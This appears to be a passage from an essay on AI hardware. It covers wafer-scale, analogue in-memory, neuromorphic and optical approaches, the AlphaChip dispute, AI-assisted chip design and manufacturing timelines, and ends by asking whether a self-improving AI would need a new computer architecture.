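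Weight streaming is a poor way to generate text for one user. *MLSYSIM* (2026) modelled a 180-billion-parameter model whose parameters had to arrive from outside the wafer. At an assumed 1.2 TB/s, each token took 300 milliseconds, 14 times longer than on five H100s. Tens of thousands of users could share each transfer of the weights, but each would still get only about three tokens per second.

Cerebras (2024) announced that researchers at Sandia National Laboratories had demonstrated training of a trillion-parameter model on a single system. The researchers only started the training, which showed that the software ran, as the ten steps on Frontier had. One system would have needed decades or longer to finish training such a model.

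### Computing inside memory

Another way to avoid moving parameters is to do the arithmetic where they are stored. In an analogue memory array, the ease with which current passes through each memory cell represents one parameter. The circuit applies the inputs as voltages along the rows, and the current flowing out of column j is

I_j = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + … + GₙⱼVₙ

where V is a voltage and G is the conductance of a cell. This is the multiplication and addition that a neural network layer needs, and the whole array does it in one step without fetching any parameters.

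*3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes an array of flash memory, the type used in solid-state drives, that holds 4.8 million parameters per square millimetre. At that density, 70 billion parameters would fit in about 14,600 square millimetres, or a fifth of a standard wafer, not counting the other circuits a complete chip needs.

Currents are less exact than digital numbers, because memory cells vary and their values drift over time. Circuits that convert the results back to digital form also take up space and use energy. Engineers usually train a model to tolerate the errors, but retraining a large language model is expensive. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) proposes a way to adapt an existing model without retraining all of it.

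Flash is also poorly suited to training, because its cells wear out after thousands or tens of thousands of rewrites and a large training run changes the parameters about a million times. Other memory types last longer. In 2023, IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition network on real analogue chips, in one of the larger demonstrations of its kind. The network had 45 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Apertus. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, consider computing in or near memory the most promising short-term answer to the memory bottleneck. They expect it to work alongside GPUs rather than replace them.

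### Chips that imitate neurons

Neuromorphic chips are the closest modern equivalent to the machines de Garis and Leitl wanted. Each artificial neuron has its own memory nearby and sends messages only when it is active. If most neurons are inactive most of the time, the chip does less arithmetic and moves less data. An ordinary language model gains little from this, because nearly all its multiplications happen for every token.

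*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a 370-million-parameter language model adapted to Loihi 2, an Intel research chip. The model avoids ordinary matrix multiplication, and each of its 24 blocks runs on a separate chip. The published speed and energy figures are estimates from a preliminary version. At about 15 million parameters per chip, a 70-billion-parameter model would need roughly 4,500 chips. Patel and Singh conclude that neuromorphic hardware isn't ready for the largest models.

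These results don't show how well neuromorphic chips would run the kind of brain-like algorithm Byrnes expects. The chips were designed for sparse, irregular signals, but the test used a language model, which comes from a field that developed its methods on GPUs.

### Light between chips

Optical links carry data between chips as light. Copper wires can carry the fastest signals only a metre or two, which is one reason NVIDIA puts its group of 72 fast-linked GPUs in a single rack. Optical fibre carries them much further and already connects racks. NVIDIA and others are now putting the optical parts beside the switch chip, which saves power and could eventually let many more processors share fast links.

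Google's TPU v4 system, described by Norman Jouppi and colleagues in 2023, connects 4,096 of the company's AI chips through optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect light. Operators can rearrange the connections without moving cables. The optical parts accounted for less than 5% of the system's cost and 3% of its power. Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, so optical hardware has been used to train far larger models than wafers, analogue memory or neuromorphic chips have.

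Linking processors with light requires programmers to change very little, because the processors still exchange the same messages. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that fast links between all GPUs would allow much larger training runs. Using light does little to shorten delays, though, because most of the delay comes from the processors and switches at each end.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

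Google's best-known attempt to design chips with AI is a system it now calls AlphaChip. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described it in 2021 in the *Nature* paper *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. A block of a chip may contain hundreds of memory units and millions of logic circuits, and their positions affect its speed, size and power use. AlphaChip places the memory units one at a time on a grid, and a conventional program then places the logic. AlphaChip gets a score for each layout based on estimated wire length and crowding, and it learns to place units better by trial and error over many layouts.

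The paper claimed that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who often needed months. Google used some of AlphaChip's layouts in its own chips.

In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published a test of Google's method, for which they rebuilt parts that Google had not released. A commercial program and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and keeps mostly the good ones, usually gave better layouts than Google's method. Igor Markov, a chip researcher who worked for the design-software company Synopsys, also argued that the original paper lacked fair comparisons and left out information needed to repeat its results.

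Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had skipped a central step of the method, training the system on other chips first. They said it had also used much less computing power and stopped training too early. *Nature* did not retract the paper but published an addendum. Google reported that AlphaChip had laid out 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive TPU designs, with wires 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in human layouts.

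The growing use of AlphaChip is evidence that Google's engineers found it helpful, but outsiders can't tell whether it beats the best alternative because they can't test other programs on Google's secret designs. Both sides also have a commercial interest, since Google sells access to TPUs and Synopsys sells competing software. In any case, shortening the wires by a few per cent improves a chip only modestly, and layout is only one stage of chip design.

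### AI chip design by 2026

AlphaEvolve, which also made Google's training software faster, proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU. Google's engineers checked the change and accepted it. According to the AlphaEvolve paper, other design software would have found this improvement later in the process, so the change probably made no difference to the finished chip. It did show that a language model could safely edit a chip design.

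OpenAI has described somewhat larger effects. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in October 2025 that AI had considerably reduced the area of some parts of a chip the company was designing with Broadcom. He said human experts usually had the same changes on their own lists, but would have needed another month to get to them. OpenAI hasn't published measurements.

Vungarala, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *LIMCA*, used a language model to design analogue in-memory circuits. The system writes the circuit description, tests it in a simulator and searches for designs that meet the user's limits, all without human intervention. So an AI can already design small pieces of one of the architectures that might replace the GPU, though the team tested its circuits only in simulation.

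In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had turned a 219-word description into a complete layout for a simple processor in 12 hours. The company compared the processor's speed to that of a cheap laptop processor from around 2011. The layout followed rules that universities use for research, so no factory could make it without further work. A leading AI chip has far more circuits than this processor and must work with new kinds of memory and packaging.

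Chip design suits AI in one respect, because software can simulate a circuit and, for some changes, prove that the new version does the same thing as the old one. Errors are costly, and a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group found that only 14% of chip projects got a fully working product from their first manufactured version. An AI that raised this rate could save more time than one that drew layouts faster.

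### From a finished design to a working cluster

Designing a leading AI chip commonly takes two years or more. The table shows the usual steps after that, with round estimates of how long each takes for an advanced chip. Actual times vary with the factory, the queue and the number of faults.

| Step | Typical time | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Make the masks (patterns for printing circuits) and the first wafers | ~3–5 months | Slightly, through better scheduling |
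| Cut, package and connect the chips to memory | ~1–2 months | Slightly |
| Test the first chips and adapt the software | ~3–6 months | Yes, especially diagnosis and programming |
| Correct a fault and make new chips, if needed | ~3–6 months more | Yes, by preventing the fault |
| Produce chips in large numbers | ~4–6 months | Slightly |
| Install and test the cluster in a finished building | ~1–4 months | Partly, but people still have to connect it |

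Without a serious fault, these steps take about one to two years in total. A new building with enough electricity often takes one to three years, although the operator can prepare it while the factory makes the chips. Some projects have been quicker. Google got its first TPU into data centres 15 months after the project began, using an older and simpler manufacturing process. In 2024 xAI set up a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 122 days, but it used an existing factory building and chips that NVIDIA already sold.

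Suppose designing a chip takes 24 months and the remaining work takes 18. An AI that cut design to two months would roughly halve the total, from 42 months to 20. To go much further, it would have to speed up the physical work. Making an advanced wafer takes around a thousand steps, many of which can't start until the previous one has finished. A factory can rush a small batch, but not every wafer.

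Even with a better design, parts shortages can add to the wait. Patel and Singh cite a forecast that high-bandwidth memory, which most AI chips need, will stay scarce until at least the end of 2027.

An AI could change its machine in smaller ways without waiting for new chips. It could reconfigure Google's optical switches or reprogram FPGAs, the type of chip in de Garis's machine. FPGAs are usually slower and less efficient than purpose-built chips, but an AI could use them to test a new circuit. Cerebras also improved its machine substantially without redesigning the silicon. The CS-4 runs essentially the same wafer as before at about twice the clock speed, which required better cooling and power supply.

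### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better in principle. Her argument is a reason to doubt that today's combination of GPUs and neural networks is the best one available.

"The Hardware Lottery" (Sara Hooker, 2020) uses neural networks as its main example of an idea held back by the available hardware. Researchers had worked out the basic method of training them by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly and most of the field worked on other things. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, researchers did similar work with a few machines containing GPUs. If video games hadn't created a market for GPUs, people might still think of neural networks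 as a dead end.

GPUs have also influenced which neural networks people build. Patel and Singh describe a "hardware-driven trajectory" in the design of attention, the part of a language model that uses earlier text. Each version stored less data per token, mainly so that processors could fetch it faster. GPUs also handle regular patterns of zeros well but gain much less from irregular ones, so a network with few, scattered connections, as in the brain, may look worse on a GPU than it would on another machine.

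A self-improving AI could inherit this bias. If it tests every idea on GPUs and keeps whatever learns most in an hour, it will favour ideas that GPUs run well. It could instead count the operations an idea needs and estimate its speed on an imaginary machine, or run a slow simulation of that machine. This would work for ideas that show promise at a small scale. An idea that becomes useful only in a very large model might be too slow to test without building the right hardware first.

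So the success of neural networks on clusters doesn't rule out a better alternative, but Hooker's argument doesn't establish that one exists or how much better it would be. Many ideas that ran badly on GPUs may have worked poorly on any hardware.

### Needed, useful or preferred

The evidence suggests that self-improvement can start without a new computer architecture, because laboratories already use AI on clusters of GPUs and TPUs to speed up work on its successors. A different type of AI might need another machine to get started, but it would only be an additional way to begin self-improvement.

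Self-improvement might also stall early without a new architecture. Nobody can rule this out, but tests of existing machines give it little support. Wafer-scale chips generate a single stream of text several times faster than GPUs, but their total output is about the same and they process input much more slowly. If the self-improvement loop is short of computing power for experiments, more GPUs would probably help at least as much as wafer-scale chips. The best evidence for a hardware limit concerns delays and slow links in very large training runs. Optical connections would ease the slow links, but they improve a cluster rather than replace it.

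Alternative machines are also still scarce. According to The Next Web, Cerebras expects to have 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity in use or under contract by the end of 2027. If all of that capacity were used for its newest systems, they could do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 350,000 H100s, or 2% of what the largest known AI data centres could already do in late 2026.

A capable AI would probably choose different hardware for some of its work, as companies already do when speed for one user is worth paying for. But the faster an AI improves its algorithms, the riskier it is to build a chip for any one of them. If a chip takes 18 months to make and the AI changes its basic method every six months, the design may be out of date before the first cluster starts running. A machine with better memory and links would still be useful after such a change, while one built around a particular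 kind of neuron might not be. Such an AI would have good reason to rewrite its software for existing clusters first and order specialised chips once its methods had settled.
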